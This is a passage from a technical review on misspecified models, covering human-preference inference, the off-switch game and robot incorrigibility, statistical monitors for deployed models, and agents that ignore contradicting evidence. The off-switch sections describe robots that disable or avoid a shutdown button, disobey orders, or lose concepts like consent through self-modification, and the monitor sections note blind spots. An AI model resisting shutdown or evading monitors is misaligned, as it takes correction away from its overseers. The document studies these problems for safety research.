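Their simulation of procrastination shows how such an error develops. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. Finishing early is slightly better, so a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. The system is given that a day's work lowers her utility by 1 and has to infer how much finishing raises it. After six days of waiting, a model based on noisy rationality is very confident that the value of finishing is less than 1. When she finally does the work, the model attributes all her choices to noise, and its estimate returns almost to where it started. A second model, which allows for hyperbolic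 discounting (the tendency to overweight immediate effort and rewards), never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about finishing.

The first model corrected itself only on the final day. A digital assistant that had relied on it on day six might have cancelled a task that mattered to her.

A system can predict people's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99% of the days correctly, and could outscore one that understands the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong. Choosing the model with the best predictions would then favour the wrong goal.

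### Treating surprising behaviour as evidence against the model

Designers often fix β in advance. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead has the robot estimate β during use. It also interprets a low β as a sign that the robot's model explains the person's actions poorly, which can happen even if the person is rational. For example, the person may be walking around a spill that the robot doesn't know about.

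Suppose the robot considers only two values, β = 5 for a reliable model and β = 0.2 for an unreliable one. An action that is worse by 1 has a probability of 0.0067 if β = 5 and 0.45 if β = 0.2, so seeing one multiplies the odds that the model is unreliable by 67. An expected action multiplies the odds that the model is reliable by only 1.8, so about seven are needed to offset one surprising action. If the odds start even, ten expected actions raise them to about 370 to 1 in favour of the model. One surprising action then reduces them to 5.5 to 1, and a second makes them 12 to 1 against it.

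Surprising measurements lower the robot's estimate of β, which spreads the predicted positions of the person over a wider area, whereas in a basic Kalman filter they have no effect on the stated uncertainty. The robot also gradually discounts old observations, as a filter with fading memory does, because a model that fitted someone's behaviour a minute ago may not fit it now.

Fisac and colleagues tested this with a small quadcopter that had to cross a room where a person was walking. The quadcopter rejected any path on which the predicted probability of a collision exceeded 1%. To save time, the software used the probability at the single most dangerous moment instead of over the whole path. This underestimates the risk, but the quadcopter kept replanning as new predictions arrived.

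They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated quadcopter, comparing the adaptive method with fixed values of β = 0.05 and β = 10. When people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model, all three methods performed similarly. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its destination sooner. Both fixed settings brought the robot closer to the person. This is surprising for β = 0.05, which should make the robot cautious. It may be because a very spread-out prediction puts little probability on any one spot, so a path close to the person can still pass the 1% test.

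In a third test, people walked to two goals that were in the robot's model and then to one that wasn't. The distances were similar for all three methods, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the simulated quadcopter, and a flight near a real person was only a demonstration. The results therefore support using the method to predict people who ignore the robot, but not yet people who respond to it. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of research.

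### Corrections that no known goal explains

Unlike a drone, a household robot has to learn what people want as well as avoid them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to a robot arm with seven joints. The arm estimated β and the person's goal together. A low β for every goal was evidence that the robot's list of goals was missing something.

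In the first study, 12 people guided the robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's possible goals combined three features: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the correct goal had a high β in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the robot's features, β was low for every goal.

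The method failed when a missing feature overlapped with a known one. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was what mattered. Paths that avoided the body but passed near the laptop gave low confidence, so more varied demonstrations could have exposed the mistake.

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The robot has to respond quickly, so Bobu and colleagues estimated β from how efficient the push was. The software calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and then

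estimated β ∝ 1/(actual push² − smallest push²)

Suppose a person pushes with a strength of 10. If a push of 9 would have lowered the cup just as far, the difference between the squared strengths is 19. If a push of 5 would have been enough, the difference is 75 and the estimate of β is about four times lower. In that case, most of the effort probably went into something the robot has no feature for, such as turning the cup upright. The robot multiplies its usual update by the probability that its known features explain the push, so it learns little from a push it can't explain.

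They compared this method with ordinary learning in a study of 12 other people. When the robot knew the relevant feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. When it didn't, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and participants reported less unintended learning. But they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The robot still could not learn the desired behaviour without the missing feature.

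Low confidence leaves open what the robot should do next. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person might stop and ask for clarification, while one doing a set task near a person might discard the correction and carry on. Discarding corrections has the same weakness as gating a sensor, because it throws away the input that could reveal what the model lacks. Asking seems safer whenever the person has time to answer.

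The method also can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong assumption about how people make mistakes. If the list of goals is long enough, some wrong goal will fit almost any single correction, so the robot needs many varied corrections to detect the problem.

### Why an uncertain machine might accept being switched off

People can also correct a machine by switching it off, but a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argued that the machine's uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason.

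In their game, a robot can act at once, which is worth an uncertain amount U to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. A rational person allows the action only if U is not negative. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as either other option.

Suppose the robot assigns an 80% probability to the action being worth 10 and 20% to its being worth −20. Acting is worth 4 on average, while waiting for a perfect supervisor is worth 8. If the supervisor makes the wrong decision in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting as long as e is below one third. The table shows the same calculation for more confident robots.

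| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect supervisor | Highest supervisor error rate at which waiting is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.99% | 9.997 | 9.999 | 0.02% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain will wait only for a supervisor who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes waiting more attractive than in this table. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they found that

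incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As σ² approaches zero, the first term disappears and only the loss from being overruled remains. More data usually shrink a system's uncertainty even when every hypothesis it considers is false, so a robot with a wrong model can lose its reason to wait as it learns.

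The argument requires the robot to aim to benefit the person, to be uncertain about what does so, and to start with accurate beliefs about U. The person's decisions must be good enough to inform the robot. The person must also be the robot's only source of information. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot might disable the switch, learn about U some other way and then decide for itself.

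Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person with limited reasoning ability who sends the machine signals about their preferences. They find that the machine still leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the original game as a special case of a longer interaction, in which learned rewards give the machine a reason to defer.

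A machine that accepted every order would not be safe either. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) ask when a machine may refuse an order. They add that operators should sometimes reject the refusal, because machines can be wrong too.

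### When the true goal is missing

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that infers the person's preferences using a correct model can do better than one that always obeys. But in their simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient and could still do better than one that always obeyed.

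A simple case shows why missing features cause disobedience. Suppose a car can travel at 30, 50 or 70 kilometres per hour, and its model allows only that the passenger likes speed or dislikes it. The best speed is then either 70 or 30, so the car would never obey an order to drive at 50, no matter how often the passenger repeated it. If the model included a preference for a safe speed, the order would make sense.

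Milli and colleagues used this effect to detect missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and calculates whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had been its only evidence about the person's preferences. A robot with a good enough set of features would nearly always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, the robot treats its model as missing features and continues to obey. In simulations, this robot outperformed one without the check when features were missing and matched it when none were. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

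*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes games in which a robot is uncertain about the person's preferences and still can't be stopped. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In the simplest game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of robots, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, so the robot calculates a value of either 2 or 54.

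The faulty robot starts out as uncertain about θ as a working one. But both values it considers are higher than the 1 it would get from the safe action and the 0 from shutting down, so no order can change its choice. The true value of −50 is not among its hypotheses. Even if the person always gives the best order, the average result is

(0.5 × 2) + (0.45 × 1) − (0.05 × 50) = −1.05

The first term covers the games in which θ is 0, and the others cover working and faulty robots when θ is 1. The person would do better not to use the robot. Carey chose these figures to make the point, and if fewer than about 6% of robots had the error, the average would be positive even without an off switch. So the example shows that uncertainty can fail to protect people, but not how often it would.

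Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already advised designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct. Carey argues that giving the robot more hypotheses cannot guarantee this, because the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can reason about all possible worlds and values. Designers therefore have to take shortcuts, any of which could contain an error.

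Carey also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' check. Suppose a robot's software treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The person always orders the good one, and the robot, unable to distinguish the two, predicts every order correctly. It passes the check and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every order to do so.

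*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how a machine could lose a hypothesis after deployment. A system that modifies itself to score better on a narrow measure might remove concepts such as consent or harm because they don't help. Corrections that rely on those concepts would then look like noise or isolated exceptions. The paper's argument is theoretical and is not presented as confirmed in deployed systems.

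### A shutdown that does not depend on the model

Another answer is to take the decision away from the faulty model. In one version of Carey's game, the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. The person can order the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky path anyway, order it to shut down before it does harm. This approach scores 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

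But a hard-coded shutdown works only if the robot lets the order reach it. If a faulty robot can reach the risky outcome while avoiding the button, it does so, because it expects a better result than from being shut down. Carey considered two ways to remove this incentive. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly, so it never does anything useful. The second, utility indifference, gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. In Carey's simple version, the robot accepts the button if avoiding it would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids it if doing so brings a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

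Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module whose code engineers could verify, and which would work even if the robot's goals, prior or list of actions were wrong. This matches the lesson from Hitomi that a fallback should not rely on the estimate in doubt. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not provide one.

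## Monitors that test a deployed model while it runs, 2019 to 2026

A shutdown module or any other fallback helps only if something triggers it at the right time. A monitor is a separate procedure that can do this. It tests a model's predictions during use and raises an alarm when they seem to have gone wrong. Recent monitors can repeat the test after every case and still limit the risk of a false alarm.

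### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can track a model's inputs, its outputs or its errors. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patients' records. If the hospital starts to admit more young adults, the inputs change, but the model may stay accurate because its training data included many young adults and their risk is easier to predict. A monitor that tracks inputs would then raise an unnecessary alarm.

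If a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children, the records may still look the same as before. The outputs would then look the same too, because the model computes them from the records. The change would be visible only in the model's errors.

A deployed model's errors are the most direct evidence of a problem, but measuring them requires the true outcome of each case (its label). *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that labels are usually unavailable when a monitor has to decide, so many monitors rely on the model's inputs instead. Some labels never arrive, as when a bank refuses a loan and can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

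### Tests for any change in the data

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018; presented at a conference in 2019) compared ways of detecting shift without labels. These tests compare a batch of new inputs with a batch from the original source, whereas out-of-distribution detectors evaluate one input at a time.

Comparing images pixel by pixel takes a lot of data, so most of the methods first compressed each image into a few numbers. The best compression overall was the ten probabilities an ordinary image classifier gives its ten classes. For each class, the test measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. It reported a shift if any of the ten gaps was significant at the 0.5% level, which kept the total risk of a false alarm to 5%.

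Rabanser and colleagues applied ten kinds of shift, at several strengths, to photographs and handwritten digits. The table shows the share of shifts that this test detected.

| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten kinds | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Faint noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Some images of one class removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
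| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

Another method trained a network to distinguish new images from old ones. It detected 21% of shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000. The methods that compress images miss any shift lost in the compression, as does BayesFlow's check on summary statistics.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Some of the shifts these tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The test correctly detected a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate. They even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

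One proposal for estimating the harm was to label only the new images that looked least like the old ones and check the classifier's accuracy on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a monitor that ignores harmless shifts altogether. It works in three steps:

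1. Use labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper limit on the model's original error rate.
2. As labels arrive during use, calculate a lower limit on the current error rate.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance that the operator has chosen.

They tested this on a network that read handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently trigger the alarm, but moving the digits did, even though people would probably find that change the least troublesome. Harmful shifts are therefore hard to identify by eye.

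The monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose the alarm level is 15%, and a model makes errors in 10% of its first 1,000 cases and 30% of later cases. The average passes 15% only after another 333 cases, even if the monitor measures the error rates exactly. (The worked figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.)

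### Testing by betting

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared tests for detecting a sudden, lasting shift, and the most sensitive one used a method called testing by betting. Suppose a system's maker claims that the system misses 10% of cases. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the true miss rate is 30%. It multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after each miss and by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.778 after each success.

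If the claim is true, the average multiplier is

(0.1 × 3) + (0.9 × 0.778) = 1

If the system is correct, the bet is fair, so the stake does not grow on average from its starting value of 1. The monitor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 100. A correct system has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering the alarm, because if more than 1% of such bets reached 100 and stopped there, the average stake would be more than 1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the monitor runs and however often someone checks it.

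If the true miss rate is 30%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

(0.3 × log 3) + (0.7 × log 0.778) = 0.154

per case. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the alarm takes about 30 cases. For example, 9 misses in the first 30 cases bring the stake to just over 100.

The stake is also the factor by which Bayes' rule would change the odds of a 30% miss rate against a 10% one. But the limit on false alarms holds even if the 30% figure is badly wrong, so the monitor can reject the maker's claim without a correct alternative.

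A poor alternative delays the alarm or prevents it. If the true miss rate is 20%, the alarm takes about 250 cases. At 15%, the stake tends to shrink, and the alarm would sound in fewer than one run in five, however long the system ran. Splitting the stake between several bets can reduce this problem. With half on a miss rate of 15% and half on 30%, the monitor would detect a true rate of 15% in about 430 cases, and a true rate of 30% only about five cases later than before. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected delay shrinks as the shift becomes more harmful.

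### Repeated tests and cumulative sums

An ordinary statistical test limits false alarms only if the analyst chooses the sample size in advance and tests once. A team that tests a new batch every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas repeated a test with a 10% limit on false alarms as the data grew to 1,000 observations. The share of runs with a false alarm soon rose above 10%, while the betting method stayed within the limit.

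The team could instead divide the 5% among all its tests, but each test would then be less sensitive. If each test gets half the share of the previous one, the twelfth has a significance level of about 0.001%. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the betting method gave tighter limits than ordinary tests corrected in this way.

Betting also has a weakness, because the stake shrinks while the system works well. After 100 cases at the claimed miss rate of 10%, the stake would typically be about 1/100,000, and it would have to grow from there to reach 100.

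The cumulative-sum chart, which Page introduced in 1954, avoids this. In betting terms, it resets the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The table compares the two methods when the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%.

| Good cases before the change | Delay of the simple bet (alarm at 100) | Delay of the chart (alarm at 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 30 cases | about 60 cases |
| 100 | about 106 cases | about 60 cases |
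| 1,000 | about 787 cases | about 60 cases |

In return, the chart gives a weaker guarantee. Because it keeps restoring the stake, it will eventually raise a false alarm. It guarantees only that the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least the alarm level, here 10,000. Lowering the level to 100 would halve the delay to about 30 cases, but could allow a false alarm about every 100 cases. In this example, each additional 30 cases of delay makes the guaranteed average time between false alarms 100 times longer. The longer delay is usually worthwhile, because operators learn to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false.

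The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, is similar but adds up bets started at every past step. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a modern form in which the monitor invests a new dollar at each step, so some of the money is always newly invested when the change comes.

*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) objects that both classic procedures make very strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. In the example, these assumptions are the miss rates of 10% and 30%. For a complex model, the designer may not know how errors are distributed in normal operation, let alone after a shift.

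### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids most of these assumptions by using only the ranks of errors. Suppose a hospital's model predicts how many days patients will stay. The hospital collects 99 recent cases that the model was not trained on and sorts the model's errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 3 days, the hospital reports each new prediction as plus or minus 3 days.

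If the new patient comes from the same process as the 99 others, the model's error on the new patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that this error is no larger than the 90th smallest, in which case the interval contains the true length of stay. This holds even if the model is badly wrong, because large errors make the intervals wide.

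The 90% is an average over all patients. The intervals could be right for only 50% of the patients in a group that makes up one ninth of the total, and for 95% of everyone else. The guarantee also requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the same cases is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If patients start to stay much longer than the model predicts, more than 10% of the true values will fall outside the intervals.

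#### Betting against exchangeability

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that tests whether data are still exchangeable. The monitor ranks each new error among the earlier ones and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, all numbers in that range are equally likely, and earlier numbers don't help to predict the next one. The monitor bets that the numbers will be mostly low or mostly high, and moves its stake towards whichever bet has been winning. If the total stake grows large, that is evidence that the data are no longer exchangeable. Mathematicians call the record of a fair bet a martingale, so the record of this stake is called an exchangeability martingale.

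In one experiment, models learned to predict the quality of white wines and were then given red wines. With a neural network, the monitor raised an alarm within 55 red wines in half of the runs. For a different type of model, the median delay was 156 wines when the monitor's score used signed errors, which show whether a prediction was too high or too low, and 720 when it used only the size of the errors. With the size alone, at least a quarter of the runs produced no alarm in 1,000 red wines.

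The fastest monitor measured only how far each wine was from the nearest one in the training data, without using the quality ratings. Its median delay in detecting the shift was 29 wines. But a monitor like this doesn't measure whether the shift harms the predictions.

#### Ignoring shifts that the model can handle

Prinster and colleagues tried to keep the speed of these bets while avoiding unnecessary alarms. Their system runs two bets side by side. The first uses only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the system starts giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. The second then tests whether the errors match what this reweighting predicts.

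If only the first bet grows, the shift is probably harmless. If both grow, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the second grows, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as with the new microbe.

In a test on medical spending data, a harmless shift triggered false alarms in the ordinary conformal monitor but not in the reweighted one. Prinster and colleagues also compared how many cases the monitors took to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The first two columns of results are for monitors with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two are for monitors that allow one false alarm every 20,000 cases on average.

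| Data | Reweighted bet | Error-rate test | Reweighted bet, restarting | Error-rate test, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The error-rate tests follow Podkopaev and Ramdas. The betting method was at least three times as fast under the stricter rule, but most of this advantage disappeared when both methods could restart. All four monitors received the true outcome immediately after each prediction, which rarely happens in deployment.

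The first four versions of the paper left an assumption out of a central theorem. The fifth adds the assumption and gives a counterexample to the theorem without it. Prinster and colleagues say the correction does not affect the experiments.

### Intervals that adapt without raising an alarm

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, took a different approach, which is to keep adjusting the intervals until they contain the truth often enough. Their method uses a working miss rate a, which starts at the target of, say, 10%. After each case,

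new a = a + γ × (0.1 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. They used a step size γ of 0.005. A miss therefore lowers a by 0.0045, which makes the next interval wider, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss.

This brings the long-run miss rate to 10% whatever process generates the data. After T cases, the actual miss rate differs from 10% by at most 181/T. This bound is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases but 18 points after 1,000, so the guarantee is of little use in the short run. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream of data.

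Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of share price volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed value of a failed to cover the volatility of shares in Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, while the adaptive intervals kept their coverage close to 90%.

But good coverage doesn't mean that the model is right. The proof relies on the interval becoming infinitely wide when a falls below zero, so that it can't miss. Suppose the hospital's model becomes so bad that every finite interval misses, and the hospital never updates its 99 reference cases. After 23 misses in a row, a is below zero. The method then gives infinite intervals until a is positive again, gives a finite one that misses, and repeats the cycle. In the long run, coverage is exactly 90%, as promised, but the predictions are useless because nine intervals in ten allow any length of stay and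 the tenth is wrong.

Adaptive intervals have no built-in alarm. A betting monitor that tracked misses would detect this sudden failure at the fifth miss. But if the model got worse slowly, the intervals would widen to compensate, the miss rate would stay near 10%, and the monitor would probably not raise an alarm. Operators who use adaptive intervals should therefore also monitor their width, or keep testing the original fixed intervals in the background.

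### When true outcomes are late or missing

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method still works if labels arrive late, but the wait adds to the detection delay. Suppose a hospital discharges 10 patients a day and a model predicts which of them will return within 30 days. A monitor that needs 30 cases to detect a shift has enough patients after three days, but their outcomes take another 30 days to arrive. By then the model has assessed about 330 patients since the shift.

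#### Monitoring with no labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, trained a second model to estimate a deployed model's errors from its inputs. Their monitor raises an alarm when high estimated errors become more common. The estimates don't have to be accurate as long as they separate most large errors from small ones.

On four datasets with artificial shifts, Amoukou and colleagues' monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the shifts came from real differences between states and years, Amoukou and colleagues' monitor detected only 48% of harmful shifts, though just 2% of its alarms were false.

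The method's limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that small-error cases wrongly flagged by the second model don't become more common, which the operator can't check without labels. The method can also miss a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If the new microbe doesn't change how patients' records look, the second model will estimate the same errors as before.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between predictive models as a warning sign of failure. They report few false alarms under harmless shifts, and they tested the method on a large hospital dataset. Like ensembles, the method misses errors that all the models share.

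Some monitors that work without labels assume a particular kind of shift. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that only the frequency of the outcomes changes, which is called label shift, so its method would not suit a pandemic in which the disease's symptoms also change.

#### Combining a few labels with many predictions

If an operator can label a small share of cases, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, offer a way to avoid these assumptions. A second model supplies artificial labels for the remaining cases, and the real labels correct its mistakes. In the simplest version,

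estimated error rate = (rate from artificial labels on unlabelled cases) + (true rate − rate from artificial labels, both on labelled cases)

Suppose the error rate calculated from the artificial labels is 12% on 1,500 unlabelled cases and 14% on 100 labelled cases, where the true rate is 20%. The estimate is then 12% + (20% − 14%) = 18%. It is right on average even if the artificial labels are poor, but poor labels do little to reduce its random error. The monitor therefore uses past data to set how much weight the artificial labels get.

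Zhang and colleagues tested this with one real label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the error rate passed the safe limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the real labels. A label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) never raised an alarm.

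They also monitored a small language model answering multiple-choice and other factual questions, which became harder from step 200. The error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Better artificial labels made the alarm come earlier, at step 450 on average with labels from GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 with labels from a much smaller model.

The gains are modest, and the delays are still long. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, which many operators would find too high. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays. But the method needs no assumption about the type of shift or the quality of the artificial labels, so it seems the better choice where some labels are available. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) combines labelled and unlabelled batches in a betting-based test that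 also limits false alarms.

### What a silent monitor does not prove

A model can be wrong even when its monitor raises no alarm. The 1% in the betting example limits false alarms but does not measure how often the monitor misses a real fault. The monitor may have seen too few cases, the labels may not have arrived yet, or the test may be betting on the wrong alternative. The fault may also affect only a small group of people, so that the model's errors on them hardly change the average.

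Most of these monitors look for changes from an earlier period, so they can't detect a fault that was already there. If a model missed 30% of cases in one group of patients when the hospital tested it, and still does, the monitor has no change to detect. A monitor can also fail to raise an alarm because its input has failed, for example if the hospital stops recording outcomes.

An operator who wants evidence that the system is working has to test for that directly, for example by reversing the bet. If a miss rate of 20% would be unacceptable, the monitor can test the claim that the rate is 20% by betting that it is 10%. It halves its stake at each miss and multiplies it by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 at each success. If the system really misses 10% of cases, a stake of 1 grows to 100 after about 125 cases. This is strong evidence that the miss rate was below 20% for at least some of those cases, but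 the next case may come from a different process.

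## Language-model agents that see contrary evidence and carry on, 2023 to 2026

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command or a search, and the program carries it out and returns the result as text before the model writes the next action. Because the agent receives new evidence at every step, it could in principle correct itself without a monitor. Several studies published in 2026 found that agents often carry on as before after receiving a result that contradicts their assumptions about the situation.

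### Where an agent's model of its situation lies

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, define an agent's world model as its representation of its task, its environment, its tools and its own state. Most agents hold part of this representation in their parameters, which stay fixed after training, and the rest in their instructions and the text they have produced so far. An agent looking for a knife might have learned in training that knives are usually in drawers, read in its instructions that the kitchen is locked, and written two steps ago that it has already searched the table, and any of these could be wrong.

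A Kalman filter has to respond to any measurement that passes its gate, because its update rule adds a calculated share of the residual to the estimate. A language-model agent has no such rule: the program adds each new observation to the text, and the model continues the text in whatever way its training makes likely. No step computes a prediction of the observation or a residual, so the program adds an observation that contradicts twenty earlier lines in the same way as one that agrees with them.

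Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, contrast how language-model agents handle evidence with Bayesian updating. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and listening identifies the tiger's side 85% of the time (an illustrative figure). If both sides start out equally likely, hearing the tiger twice on the left and once on the right gives an 85% probability that it is on the left, whatever the order of the sounds. But a language model receives a different text for each order and may choose a different door. It also has to work out the probabilities from the text again at every step, because they don't carry over from the previous one. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that more reasoning or a longer text doesn't solve this, since both add words without maintaining a probability.

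### Remembered facts, supplied facts and the agent's own record

Before agents were common, researchers studied a simpler conflict, between what a model had learned in training and the text supplied with a question. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages to contradict the training data, and found that models often gave the remembered answer anyway. Jian Xie and colleagues reported in 2023 that newer models usually accepted a contrary text if it was coherent, but tended to keep the remembered answer when other supplied texts supported it. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou found that models also made the opposite mistake, replacing correct remembered answers with false ones from the text. These studies tested single questions on models that are now several generations old.

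An agent can also be misled by the record of its own actions. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this with current models in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents mid-task, saved the text record and the state of the simulated world, changed one of the two, and let another model continue.

In the first experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from 319 points at which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had entered a wrong value. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that were correct at the end.

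| Change to the record | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Added note with no useful content | 51% |
| Added note that names the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two records both contain the correct value, but only the true note helped. A likely explanation is that the rewritten record shows the work as finished, so the agent has no reason to do it. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the two changes also differ in their position in the text and apparent author. Of the continuations, 71% used every step they were allowed, and some might have recovered with more.

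In the second experiment, after an agent changed a database, Pakhomov and colleagues set the receipt to report success or failure, and separately kept or removed the change. The table shows how often the whole task succeeded.

| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt reports failure | 45% | 38% |
| Receipt reports success | 28% | 49% |

The true receipt gave the better result in both cases, so the agents relied on the receipt at least some of the time instead of checking the database. The pattern was statistically significant at the study's main threshold in six of the eight models.

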